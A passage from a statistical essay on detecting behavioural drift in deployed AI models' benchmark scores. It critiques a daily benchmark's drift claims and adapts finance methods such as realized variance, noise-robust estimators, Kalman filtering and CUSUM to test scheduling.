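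The next step is to check whether run noise persists from one run to the next. If a crowded group of servers lowers today's score and is still crowded tomorrow, two daily runs contain less information than two independent ones. The tester can check for this by calculating the correlation between consecutive scores. Query noise weakens that correlation because it is independent from run to run. In the example with 1,000 queries, run noise makes up 62.5% of the variance of a score, so a correlation of 0.5 in the run noise produces a correlation of only about 0.31 in the scores. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.625 corrects for this. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, because unrelated scores often show a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction by chance.

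If the correlation ρ in the run noise fades by the same factor with each further run, the effective number of independent runs is approximately

number of runs × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Thirty daily runs with a correlation of 0.5 average out run noise about as well as 10 independent runs. The average of thirty runs of 1,000 queries then has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 0.46 if the noise were independent. Running twice as often over the same thirty days would help very little, because runs twelve hours apart would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, and sixty of them would be equivalent to 10.3 independent runs. The extra queries would still reduce query noise, but it is already small at this run size.

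The tester has to decide which lasting variation counts as noise, because statistical methods cannot. A server setting that lowers scores for two days is a real change in behaviour, so a tester who wants to detect such changes should not count it as noise. A change during the calibration period also inflates the noise estimate and makes later alarms less sensitive. Plotting the scores in order helps reveal a step or a trend. The tester can also run the panel on an open-weight model on their own computer. If that model's weights and software stay fixed but its scores still move beyond its own query noise, the cause is probably the panel or the grading.

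### Testing GardenBench's daily scores

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually frequent public test of deployed models. The test has about 105 pass-or-fail questions (the paper also gives 102, and its list adds up to 107) in 11 suites, covering tasks such as identifying birds, decoding ciphers and counting clothes in a wardrobe. A run starts at 2 a.m. and costs roughly $50 for all 16 models. The paper analyses the runs from 17 to 31 August 2026.

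The paper says that five of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, ran less often than daily because of budget limits, but some of their reported scores suggest otherwise. GPT-5.5's pass rate on the nine questions about books was 9.63%, which two or three runs could not produce. It fits 13 passes out of 135, or nine questions on each of fifteen days.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues describe the daily changes as slight, but large enough to alter the models' ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August. The researchers found no consistent trend for any model and concluded that the fluctuations suggest models "may both progress and degrade post-deployment".

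That conclusion does not follow, because unchanged models would produce similar changes in rank. At a true rate of 70%, the binomial standard error for 105 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 105), or about 4.5 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of 6.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If those were their true rates and neither model changed, GPT-5.5 would still score higher on about 44% of days.

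The 4.5-point estimate is probably too high, because the binomial formula treats all questions as equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 94% of the bird questions and 11% of the book questions, and a model's answers vary less when it nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Allowing for differences between suites lowers its standard error to about 3 points, and allowing for differences within suites would lower it further. With 3 points of noise in each score, the weaker model would still score higher about 41% of the time.

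The way GardenBench combines its suites also explains why some models look less stable than others. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the largest swings, cannot process images, so they answered only the four text suites, about 35 questions in total. Each suite counts equally towards the overall score, and one of the four has only five questions. A single changed answer in that suite moves a DeepSeek model's score by 5 points, compared with 1.8 points for a model that takes all 11 suites. One of its example questions is "What date is it today?", and the correct answer changes every day even though the question is frozen.

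Strict marking also makes the scores sensitive to style. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the model adds an explanation, and report that Anthropic's models often added one. This may be why Claude Opus 5 passed only 5% of the questions on mixing paint, compared with 57% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. An update that made Opus 5 answer more briefly could raise its score greatly without making it any better at judging colour.

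This does not prove that the models stayed the same. GardenBench gives each model one attempt at each question per day, so a single day's results cannot separate query noise from a change that affects the whole run. The fifteen days together could reveal run noise only if it were large. If query noise had a standard error of 3 points, the daily scores would need a standard deviation of about 3.9 points for the excess to be significant at the 5% level. Running the benchmark ten times on one day would cost about $500 and measure every model's query noise directly. Day-to-day variation beyond that level would be evidence of run noise or drift.

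GardenBench's most specific claim of drift comes from an earlier trial, which ran from 20 to 28 July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July, and its score fell slightly the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced on X that it had changed the model after deployment to improve it. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that those changes may have made the model worse within days.

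OpenAI also published an engineering article on 29 July about its work on the GPT-5.6 family. The company had rewritten the code that performs the model's calculations, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. It had also improved the small draft model that proposes tokens for the main model to check, and changed how it spreads requests across machines. Such work can alter rounding and therefore individual answers. The article does not give dates for the changes or report any change in the quality of answers. OpenAI's stated aim was to serve more tokens with the same hardware while preserving the model's intelligence.

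A fall after a record high is also to be expected by chance. The highest of nine scores from an unchanged model is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the model's true rate, so with a standard error of 3 points, the next score would typically be 4 or 5 points lower. Cohere's Command A+ also fell on 27 July, from above Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to below both, and changes to GPT-5.6 Sol could not have caused that. Running GPT-5.6 Sol several more times that day would have shown whether its lower score was due to more than chance, at a fraction of the $50 cost of running the full set of models.

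## What finance found about sampling too often

Around the turn of the century, economists who study market prices found that beyond a certain frequency, extra observations made their standard measure of price movement worse, even though each one added information. They also derived a formula for the best frequency for measuring how much a price moved in total. Most testers of AI models instead want to know whether behaviour has shifted to a new level.

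### Measuring how much a price moved

Suppose a share trades at about $50, and its value typically moves by 50 cents in a day. An economist wants to measure how much it moved on one particular day. The difference between the opening and closing prices is a poor guide, because a share that loses a dollar in the morning and regains it in the afternoon ends where it began. Realized variance avoids this problem. The economist divides the day into n intervals, records the price X at the end of each, and adds up the squared changes:

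realized variance = (X₁ − X₀)² + (X₂ − X₁)² + … + (Xₙ − Xₙ₋₁)²

If the value moves in many small independent steps, this sum has the same average for any n. The average is the true variation V, which in the example is 50², or 2,500 square cents. (Economists usually take logarithms first, so that changes are percentages, but cents keep the arithmetic simple.)

A larger n makes the sum more precise. With steady volatility, its standard error is V × √(2/n), which is 141% of V for the single change from open to close and 16% for 78 changes, one for every five minutes of a 6.5-hour trading day. Bollerslev and Andersen (2006) report in *Realized Return Volatility, Asset Pricing, and Risk Management* that, in some realistic scenarios, forecasts from the true model of volatility explain up to half of the variation in realized variance, but only about 5% of the variation in squared daily changes.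 With perfect price records, an economist could measure volatility as precisely as desired from an arbitrarily short period by sampling often enough.

A share's recorded price can differ from its value. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, so a share worth $50.00 might trade at $50.01 when a buyer starts the trade and at $49.99 when a seller does. Exchanges also allow only certain prices, such as whole cents, and a large order can briefly push the price away from the share's value. Economists call this gap microstructure noise.

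Write each recorded price as X = Y + U, where Y is the value and U is noise with an average of zero and a variance of a². The change over one interval is then

Xⱼ − Xⱼ₋₁ = (Yⱼ − Yⱼ₋₁) + (Uⱼ − Uⱼ₋₁).

If the noise terms are independent of each other and of the value, the square of the second bracket averages 2a², because both prices contribute their own error. The product of the two brackets averages zero. Adding up all n intervals gives

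expected realized variance = V + 2na².

The first term stays the same however often the economist samples, but the second grows with every extra interval. In the example the noise is one cent up or down, so a² is 1 and the expected value is 2,500 + 2n. Sampling every second gives 23,400 intervals and an average of 49,300, almost twenty times the true variation. Bandi and Russell (2003) proved in *Microstructure noise, realized volatility, and optimal sampling* that realized variance over a period of any length grows to infinity as the intervals shrink.

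### The signature plot and the five-minute convention

Economists can look for this problem with a volatility signature plot, which shows average realized variance over many days against the sampling interval. Without noise, the line would be flat. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (1999) proposed the plot in *(Understanding, Optimizing, Using and Forecasting) Realized Volatility and Correlation* as a guide to choosing the sampling frequency. For a heavily traded asset, the line was highest at the shortest intervals and levelled off at about 20 minutes. They recommended that interval because longer ones would avoid little further noise and make the estimate less precise.

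Their plot for a less actively traded asset had the opposite shape, with realized variance too low at short intervals and levelling off at about 15 minutes. Changes in neighbouring intervals tended to have the same sign, probably because of inactive trading. The formula V + 2na² therefore describes the effect of independent noise, while noise that persists from one observation to the next can distort the measure in other ways.

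Economists still use such plots. *To be or not to be* (2024), a paper on how volatility changes over time, plots realized variance for intervals from one second to ten minutes, with a band of two standard errors around each estimate. *High-Frequency Estimation of the Leverage Effect under Rough Volatility with Microstructure Noise* (2026) varies the interval from 1 to 300 seconds to check its estimates of how volatility moves with the share prices of Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ait-Sahalia and Xiu (2019), in *A Hausman test for the presence of market microstructure noise*, offer a formal alternative to judging a plot by eye. They compare an estimator that is precise only without noise with a less precise one that tolerates noise. A large gap suggests that noise matters at that frequency.

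In practice, many economists use prices five minutes apart. The main evidence for this convention is Liu, Patton and Sheppard's *Does anything beat 5-minute RV?* (2015), where RV stands for realized variance. They compared over 400 estimators on 11 years of data for 31 assets, including shares, currencies and interest-rate futures, and concluded that the five-minute version is difficult to beat by a statistically significant margin.

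The true variation on a given day is unknown even afterwards, so Liu and colleagues compared each estimate with a substitute, the squared change from open to close on the following day. This substitute is very noisy but has roughly the right average, because volatility changes slowly from day to day. In the 2013 working paper, which covers 398 estimators, an average of 185 per asset were significantly worse than five-minute realized variance. With more precise substitutes, almost two thirds were worse, and only one asset, futures on the ten-year US Treasury note, had any estimator that was significantly better. For Microsoft, realized variance calculated from every recorded trade was more than three times as large as the other estimates, as the theory of noise predicts.

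These results make five minutes a safe default, but not the best choice. In the working paper's ranking of estimators by average accuracy, five-minute realized variance did not reach the top ten for any type of asset. Some of the higher-ranked estimators may be better by margins too small for the test to confirm. Hattori (2019) found in *Does 5-Minute RV Outperform Other Realized Measures in the Cryptocurrency Market?* that five-minute realized variance also performs well for Bitcoin.

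Other markets allow much faster sampling. *Frequency of Observation and the Estimation of Integrated Volatility* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2007) used signature plots to find the shortest interval that avoided noticeable distortion. It was 15 to 20 seconds for the dollar/euro exchange rate and two to three minutes for ten-year Treasury notes, though for the notes it fell to about 40 seconds on days with major US economic announcements. Both markets are very active, and the gap between buying and selling prices was under 0.02% of the price, compared with 0.04% in the $50 example. The five-minute interval therefore depends on how noisy particular markets are and has no special meaning for an AI model.

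### Deriving the best number of intervals

Sampling too rarely makes an economist's estimate imprecise, and sampling too often biases it upward. The best frequency minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

The bias is 2na², so its square is 4n²a⁴. The variance of the sum, ignoring smaller terms that involve noise, is 2Q/n. Here Q = T∫σ⁴dt, where T is the length of the day and σ² is the variance of price movement per unit of time at each moment. If volatility is steady, Q is simply V². The quantity to minimise is

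mean squared error ≈ 4n²a⁴ + 2Q/n.

Its slope with respect to n is 8na⁴ − 2Q/n². Setting that to zero gives n³ = Q/(4a⁴), so the best number of intervals is

n* = (T∫σ⁴dt / 4a⁴)^(1/3).

Chaboud and colleagues use the same formula, which they credit to later work by Bandi and Russell. They write the denominator as (2a²)², which equals 4a⁴. In *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process*, Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang (2005) also found that the best sampling frequency is finite when an economist ignores the noise, and derived an expression for that frequency.

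In the $50 example, n* is (2,500²/4)^(1/3), or 116 intervals of 3.4 minutes each. The table includes the smaller noise terms that the formula leaves out, and gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) as a percentage of the true variation.

| Interval | Number of intervals | Average realized variance (true value 2,500) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 1 | 2,502 | 142% |
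| 30 minutes | 13 | 2,526 | 40% |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 2,656 | 18% |
| 3.4 minutes | 116 | 2,732 | 17% |
| 1 minute | 390 | 3,280 | 33% |
| 1 second | 23,400 | 49,300 | 1,872% |

The error hardly changes between three and five minutes, so an economist does not need to find n* exactly. But the best interval depends strongly on the noise. Doubling the noise to two cents would lengthen the interval to 8.5 minutes, and halving it to half a cent would shorten the interval to 80 seconds.

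Researchers have since looked beyond how often to sample. Bauer, Halbleib and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Issue on High Frequency Econometrics*, describe studies of when to take a fixed number of observations. Schedules that followed trading activity or price movements gave more precise estimates than sampling at equal time intervals.

### Modelling the noise

Sampling every five minutes when trades occur every second discards 299 of every 300 prices. Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang considered this a waste of data and showed how to avoid it. If the economist models the noise and estimates it along with the volatility, sampling as often as possible is best again.

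This works because a real change in value lasts, while an error in one price disappears in the next. If the price at 10:00 is a cent too high, the change up to 10:00 is a cent too large and the following change is a cent too small. Noise therefore gives neighbouring changes a covariance of −a², while independent real movements give them a covariance of zero. The economist can use the size of these reversals to work out how much of the squared changes to attribute to noise.

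The economist does not need to know the distribution of the noise. According to the 2003 working-paper version by Aït-Sahalia and Mykland, an estimator that assumes the wrong distribution has the same variance as one that assumes the right one. Liu and colleagues note that an estimator of this kind tolerates a wrong distribution but is sensitive to noise that persists from one price to the next, which violates its assumption of independence. Economists have since developed other corrected estimators, some of which allow for persistent noise.

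The formula's "optimal frequency" therefore applies only to one measure, which is not corrected for noise. It compensates for that missing correction and sets no general limit on how often it is useful to observe something.

### The same arithmetic with model scores

A model's score, like a recorded price, is the sum of a true value and noise. If a model's true rate stays at 60% for a month and each run uses 100 fresh questions from the same large pool, the noise variance a² is 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 0.0024.

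Thirty daily runs have 29 intervals between them, so the squared changes sum to 2 × 29 × 0.0024 = 0.139 on average. The square root is 0.37, or 37 percentage points. Hourly runs have 719 intervals, and the same calculation gives 186 points, although scores can range only from 0 to 100. A tester who read these numbers as movement would conclude that the model was highly unstable, and that it became five times less stable with hourly testing, even though nothing had moved.

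Tschisgale and Wulff's 693 ten-answer averages from GPT-4o, which showed no long-term drift, would give an even stranger result. With a variance of about 0.0069 and independent noise, the square root of the summed squared changes from one average to the next would be about 3.1, or three times the full scale from 0 to 1.

The formula for n* gives the best sampling frequency if the model's true rate does change. Suppose the rate wanders in small random steps that typically add up to 10 points in a month, so V is 0.01. With 100 questions a run, n* is (0.01² / (4 × 0.0024²))^(1/3), or 1.6, which rounds to two intervals a month. With 2,000 questions, the noise variance falls from 0.0024 to 0.00012 and n* rises to 12, or one interval every two and a half days.

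Even these frequencies give poor measurements. With 2,000 questions and 12 intervals, the typical error is about 60% of the true variation. With 100 questions and two intervals, it is more than twice the true variation. The noise terms the formula omits are also large in that case, and including them makes one interval slightly better than two. Uncorrected realized variance is therefore unsuitable for small runs at any frequency.

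There is also little reason to think that a deployed model changes continually, as a share price does. News moves a share price all day, whereas Chauvin and colleagues estimate less than one change a year per endpoint. Between changes, V is zero, and the formula gives an n* of zero because taking no measurements is the only way to estimate zero movement accurately. That result is useless to someone waiting for a change.

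### Total movement and a shift in level

A tester usually wants to know whether the model has become worse, and can check by comparing its average scores from each period. Errors in individual scores partly cancel in an average but accumulate in a sum of squares.

Here are both calculations for the unchanged model with 100 questions a run:

| | Daily runs | Hourly runs |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the summed squared changes over the month | 37 points | 186 points |
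| Standard error of the difference between the two halves of the month | 1.8 points | 0.37 points |

Running hourly instead of daily makes the measure of total movement five times worse, but it improves the comparison of levels by the same factor. At a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, the smallest detectable mid-month change falls from about 5 points to 1 point. For detecting a shift in level, the only drawback of extra independent observations is their cost, provided the test accounts for the noise.

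That proviso excludes some natural alarm rules, such as raising an alarm whenever two successive scores differ by at least ten points. Scores of this kind differ that much by chance about one time in six, so an unchanged model would cause about 5 false alarms a month with daily runs and 120 with hourly runs. This rule fails for much the same reason as realized variance, because it treats each noisy change as real and more runs produce more such changes. Rules that accumulate evidence over many runs, such as CUSUM (a running total that is not allowed to fall below zero), can use frequent scores without this problem if the tester sets the alarm threshold to suit how often the model is run.

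The hourly figures also assume that the noise in each run is independent. If noise persists from one hour to the next, the standard error will be larger than 0.37 points.

Realized variance also detects a slow decline poorly, even without noise. If a model loses ten points in one step, the squared change is 0.01. If it loses the same ten points evenly over 29 daily intervals, each change is about a third of a point, and the squares add up to 0.00034. The square root of that sum is 1.9 points. Hourly sampling would reduce it to 0.4 points, although the model still ends the month ten points worse. This helps economists, who want to measure volatility without interference from the average rate of return, but it hides the decline that a tester wants to detect.

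Economists use the word "drift" for the average rate at which a price rises or falls, which is narrower than behavioural drift. Andersen and colleagues point out that measuring it precisely generally takes a long period, however often an economist samples within that period. The estimate is the total change in price divided by the time, so the only prices that affect it are the first and last. Bauer and colleagues still describe estimates of drift in standard settings as noisy and dependent on long spans of data, though they also report new methods for short bursts of extreme drift.

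The same limit would apply to a model that both wanders and declines. Suppose its true rate wanders randomly by a typical 10 points in a month and also trends steadily down by 10 points a month. Over t months, the trend adds up to 10t points and the wandering to a typical 10√t points. Detecting the trend with 80% power requires it to be 2.8 times the wandering, which takes about eight months. Hourly runs would measure the model's current rate more precisely, but they could not show any sooner whether the decline was a trend or random wandering.

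This limit disappears if behaviour stays constant between rare changes. No random drift masks a change, so each additional independent score makes the estimates of the levels before and after it more precise.

### Estimating noise from successive runs

The property that spoils realized variance also makes it a good way to measure noise. When nothing real has changed, the squared difference between two successive scores averages 2a². Half the mean squared change between successive runs is therefore an estimate of the noise variance:

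a² ≈ (sum of squared changes between successive runs) / (2 × number of intervals).

Bandi and Russell proved that the corresponding estimate for prices converges on the noise variance as sampling becomes more frequent, because the real price movement in each interval shrinks while the noise does not. Chaboud and colleagues apply this estimate to one-second price changes. A tester does not need such short intervals if real changes are rare, because most neighbouring runs will have no real change between them.

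The method's main advantage over the ordinary variance of the scores is that a single change in the true rate barely affects it. Suppose the true rate drops by ten points in the middle of a month of daily runs, each with a noise standard deviation of 4.9 points. The drop affects only one of the 29 differences, so the estimate rises to about 5.1 points. The ordinary standard deviation of all thirty scores would be about 7.1 points, because half the scores are around the old level and half around the new one. If a tester used that larger figure to set an alarm threshold, the change that the alarm should catch would itself make the alarm much less sensitive.

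This protection makes the estimate of the noise variance somewhat less precise. From thirty runs with no real change, its standard error is about 32%, compared with 26% for the ordinary variance, so the tester needs about 50% more runs to reach the same precision.

Persistent run noise makes the estimate too low. If the run noise in neighbouring runs has a correlation of ρ, part of it cancels in the difference, and the method recovers only the query-noise variance plus (1 − ρ) times the run-noise variance. In the earlier example of 1,000-query runs, a correlation of 0.5 would give an estimated standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for the full noise in each score. An alarm based on the smaller figure would go off too often when comparing runs weeks apart.

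To look for this problem, the tester can borrow the idea of the signature plot and repeat the calculation for runs two, five and ten days apart. If the scores contain only independent noise, half the mean squared difference stays at a² for every gap. Persistent noise makes it rise and then level off once the gap is longer than the noise lasts. Continued wandering makes it keep rising, from about 0.0026 at one day to 0.0041 at ten days in the example with 100 questions a run and 10 points of wandering a month. A single step also makes it rise with the gap, so the tester should plot the scores in order as well. A month of data contains only three separate ten-day periods, so several months of runs would give a much more reliable comparison.

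## Noise-robust estimators and how far they carry over

Comparing scores at two different spacings can show what kind of noise they contain. Economists also use such comparisons to remove the noise from realized variance, which lets them use every recorded price. The resulting estimators measure volatility well. They are poor at detecting a single modest change in an AI model, but parts of them are still useful to testers.

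### The two-scales estimator

Zhang, Mykland and Ait-Sahalia (2003), in *A Tale of Two Time Scales*, objected that sampling every few minutes makes noise matter less without measuring or correcting it. Their estimator calculates realized variance at a slow scale and a fast scale, and uses the fast one to correct the slow one. For 30 days of hourly runs, it works as follows:

1. Split the 720 runs into K = 24 interleaved grids. The first grid contains every midnight run, the second every 1 a.m. run, and so on. Each grid has 30 runs and 29 intervals.
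2. Calculate realized variance on each grid and average the 24 results.
3. Calculate realized variance on the full record, which has 719 intervals, and multiply it by 29/719.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

Let n be the number of intervals in the full record, m the number in each sparse grid, V the true variation and a² the noise variance. The expected value of the sparse average is about V + 2ma², and that of the scaled full-grid figure is (m/n)V + 2ma². The noise terms are equal, so subtracting the second from the first leaves V × (1 − m/n), which is 96% of V in this example. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing by 1 − m/n to restore the missing part.

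The table applies the estimator to runs of 100 questions with a true rate of 60%, which gives a² = 0.0024. One column assumes constant behaviour, and the other assumes a lasting 5-point step in the middle of the month.

| | Constant behaviour | 5-point step |
|---|---|---|
| Average realized variance on the sparse grids | 0.1392 | 0.1417 |
| Realized variance on the full record | 3.4512 | 3.4537 |
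| Correction (29/719 of the full-record figure) | 0.1392 | 0.1393 |
| Two-scales estimate | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.0075 | 0.0076 |

When nothing changes, the correction removes the 37 points of spurious movement that uncorrected daily runs would show, and the estimate is zero on average. But the step adds only 0.0024 to the estimate, about a third of a standard error, so the estimator would almost always miss it.

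A test for a shift in level easily detects the same step. The average scores for the two halves of the month differ by 5 points, almost 14 times the standard error of 0.37 points. With a long baseline, eight hourly runs after the step are enough to detect it with 80% power. A CUSUM that the tester checks after every run needs a stricter threshold, but it would still usually raise the alarm in under a day.

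The two-scales estimate is poorly suited to detecting drift because it squares changes. A change of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 when squared, about the same as the noise variance of a single run, and must be detected among hundreds of squared noise terms. At a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, the smallest step the estimator can detect in a month of hourly runs is about 15 points. Squaring also removes the sign, so a detected change would not show whether the model had improved or got worse.

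### Faster estimators and short records

Economists have developed several other estimators that correct for noise. One of them, pre-averaging, smooths the prices before squaring the changes. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) uses a version that divides each short window of prices in half and subtracts the average of the first half from the average of the second. It then squares these differences, adds them up over overlapping windows, rescales the total and subtracts the remaining noise.

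The window length is proportional to the square root of the number of observations. For a share with 40,000 trades a day, a typical window has 200 prices, so each average covers 100 of them and has a hundredth of the noise variance of a single price. For 720 hourly runs, the same rule would give a window of about 26 runs and compare the average of 13 hours with that of the next 13. For 30 daily runs, it would compare three days with the next three.

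Noise causes reversals, so the product of neighbouring changes tends to be negative. A realized kernel adds these products to realized variance, along with products of changes further apart, and gives less weight to the more distant ones. The negative products cancel the noise in realized variance's squared changes.

The multi-scale estimator extends the two-scales idea to many spacings. In *Efficient Estimation of Stochastic Volatility Using Noisy Observations*, Zhang (2004) chooses weights, some of them negative, that add up to one to preserve the true variation and that also cancel the noise.

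The errors of these methods shrink at different rates as the number of observations n grows. The two-scales estimator converges at the rate n^(−1/6), while Zhang's estimator, pre-averaging and suitable kernels reach n^(−1/4), the best rate attainable with noisy prices. The error in the average score of an unchanged model shrinks much faster.

| Method | Error shrinks in proportion to | Observations needed to halve the error | Reduction in error from hourly instead of daily runs |
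|---|---|---|---|
| Two scales | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many | 1.7 times |
| Multi-scale, kernels and pre-averaging | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 2.2 times |
| Average score with constant behaviour | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 4.9 times |

An economist with tens of thousands of prices a day can tolerate slow convergence, but a tester with a few dozen runs is in a much worse position, even if the model's true rate wanders as a price does. Suppose the rate typically wanders by 10 points in a month, so that V is 0.01. With 30 daily runs of 100 questions, the two-scales estimator has a typical error about as large as V itself. Even with hourly runs, which take 72,000 queries over the month, the error is still a little under half of V when the tester uses about 70 grids, which is close to the best choice.

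### Jumps that shrink at a higher frequency

Economists have also studied whether prices jump or move quickly but continuously. A tester faces a similar question when scores fall. A sudden drop suggests a release or a configuration change, while a gradual decline suggests a phased rollout or repeated retraining.

The usual method compares realized variance with bipower variation. Bipower variation multiplies the size of each change by the size of the one before it, adds up the products and rescales the total. A jump falls within a single interval, so bipower variation multiplies it only by the ordinary changes on either side, whereas realized variance squares it, which gives a large value. The difference between the two measures is therefore an estimate of how much of the variation came from jumps.

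Christensen and colleagues calculated it for the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index, two stock-index funds and three currency pairs from January 2007 to March 2011. After cleaning, they had over four billion observations. Noise-robust versions of both measures let them use every trade and compare the result with that from the usual five- and fifteen-minute data.

| Share of variation attributed to jumps | Every trade | 5-minute data | 15-minute data |
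|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones shares | 1.3% | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| Currency pairs | 0.4% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Stock-index funds | −1.3% | 3.9% | 8.5% |

The negative figure is measurement error around zero. Most of the apparent jumps disappeared at the highest frequency. To check this without relying on pre-averaging, Christensen and colleagues found jumps in the five-minute data and searched the trades in the same five minutes for the largest gap between neighbouring prices. The jumps in Dow Jones shares averaged 1.11% and the largest gaps averaged 0.08%, so the prices had moved quickly but in many small steps.

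Christensen and colleagues used a simulation to show how coarse sampling can produce this result. They generated continuous prices whose volatility tripled for the equivalent of 15 minutes in an eight-hour day. The standard method detected jumps although there were none, and the share of price variation it attributed to them rose as the sampling interval lengthened. They accept that the distinction depends on the observer, because a fast continuous fall has much the same consequences as a jump for a trader who looks at the market once an hour.

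High volatility alone does not explain why some of these moves went so steadily in one direction. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, proposed that prices sometimes have short, strong trends. Their test divides an estimate of the recent trend by an estimate of the recent variability. With no trend burst, the ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution. To limit the effect of noise, they first smooth the prices over three observations and use a measure of variability that allows for correlation between neighbouring changes. They also raise the alarm threshold because they calculate the ratio thousands of times.

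They tested the method on 1,000 simulated days with 23,400 prices each. The results below are for a trend estimated over 300 prices and a target false-alarm probability of 5% a day.

| Simulated event | Normal volatility | Volatility more than doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of about 0.5%, then recovery | detected on 52% of days | 17% |
| Fall of almost 1.5%, then recovery | 99% | 93% |

When volatility more than doubled but there was no trend burst, the test raised an alarm on 4.1% of days. Christensen, Oomen and Renò then applied it to data from six futures markets, mostly from 2012 to 2017. At a strict threshold of 5, they found 300 bursts in crude oil, 78 in an S&P 500 contract and 15 in corn. Prices reversed after about two thirds of the bursts they identified.

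The test needs far more observations than a tester will have, but testers face the same problem it addresses. Suppose a provider phases in a new version evenly over a week, and the score falls from 60% to 50%. A weekly tester who runs the panel just before and just after the rollout sees what looks like a sudden ten-point drop. Daily runs can show that the decline was gradual only if each includes enough queries. The best-fitting single step, halfway through the week, differs from the gradual decline by up to 4.3 points on any one day. Telling them apart with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm probability takes roughly 330 queries a day. With 100 a day, the tester will often detect the fall but be unable to tell whether it was sudden.

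### Tracking behaviour with a local-level model

The econometric approach of modelling the noise, instead of sampling less often to avoid it, has a simple counterpart for model scores. The local-level model describes a series with two equations:

true behaviour now = true behaviour at the last run + random movement with variance q

observed score = true behaviour now + noise with variance a².

This is the same random-walk-plus-noise description that economists use for prices. The Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating such models, updates its estimate after every run:

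new estimate = old estimate + G × (new score − old estimate).

The gain G is the weight on the new information. It equals P/(P + a²), where P is the uncertainty about the true behaviour just before the run, expressed as a variance. After enough equally spaced runs, P settles at (q + √(q² + 4qa²))/2.

For the model that wanders by 10 points a month, q is 0.01/30, or 0.00033, with daily runs. With 100 questions a run, P settles at 0.0011 and G at 0.31. If the old estimate is 60% and today's score is 50%, the new estimate is 56.9%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.9 for a single score.

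Hourly runs lower G to 0.07 and the standard error to 1.3 points. Extra runs always make the filter's estimate more accurate, which isn't true of uncorrected realized variance. But 24 times as many queries only halve the filter's error, because older scores become less informative about current behaviour as the model drifts.

The filter also easily handles irregular timing and runs of different sizes. If the tester misses three runs, the underlying score moves four times between measurements instead of once, so the filter uses 4q in place of q. If a run contains 400 questions instead of 100, a² falls to a quarter of its value and the new score gets more weight. The tester still has to choose or estimate q, and with only a few dozen runs the data may be consistent with anything from no wandering to a lot.

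A more serious problem is that q describes continual wandering. One ten-point step has the same squared movement, 0.01, as a typical month of wandering in this example, so a tester who estimates q from a month with one step will get a filter that gives the latest score the wrong weight most of the time. After the step, the estimate moves only 31% of the way to the new level on the first run and 67% by the third. During the long periods without a change, the filter gives the latest score too much weight, which keeps its standard error at 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for a plain average of 30 unchanged runs.

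The difference between each new score and the filter's forecast is more useful for detecting a step change. In this example the differences have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so a single difference is weak evidence of a 5-point drop. Several in a row with the same sign are stronger evidence, and rules such as CUSUM accumulate that evidence over successive scores.

### How model scores differ from prices

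No published work found so far applies the two-scales, multi-scale, kernel or pre-averaging estimators to monitoring deployed AI models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing, divides methods for monitoring concept drift into those that track error rates and those that compare data distributions.

The nearest work, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), borrows the idea of volatility. It measures instability as the average absolute change in two yearly scores, one for how well a model separates categories and one for how well its stated probabilities match the outcomes. The formula does not correct for noise. For an unchanged model with a true rate of 60%, an average of this kind would show changes of about 5.5 points between successive 100-question runs.

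*Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (2026) predicts squared changes in a model's error from one block of data to the next. Its warning score was noisy for a single block, but a short rolling average correlated at 0.31 to 0.35 with later movement on two real datasets. One dataset had only six blocks, so this is modest support for smoothing before looking for change.

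An exchange records prices whether or not an economist uses them, so ignoring most of them wastes information. Scores differ because the tester has to pay for each run. Zhang and colleagues say that a method with several grids always beats sparse sampling. This is a reason to include every run already paid for in the analysis, but not to buy more runs.

Unlike an economist, the tester can also choose the noise level. In the hourly example, 72,000 queries measured the wandering with an error of a little under half its true value. If the tester puts the same queries into 16 runs of 4,500, ordinary realized variance has an error of about 45% without any correction. The elaborate estimator gains nothing here because the larger runs have already removed most of the noise.

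This equivalence no longer holds with run noise, which larger runs do not reduce. Independent run noise with a standard deviation of 2 points would add 0.012 to the realized variance of the 16 runs, more than the true variation of 0.01. The tester would then need a correction, or at least a separate estimate of the run noise.

A third difference is that models probably change in rare steps, so few testers need to estimate total variation. A tester can still use the two-scales method's noise estimate, half the mean squared change between successive runs, to set the threshold of a test for a shift in level.

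Records of model behaviour are also short. *The Moving Target* (2026) audits how open-source chat models' scores on trust benchmarks change between releases. It uses 180 evaluations but has only eight transitions between releases to compare. It treats these comparisons as descriptive, not as statistical inference, and does not address how often models in general should be re-tested.

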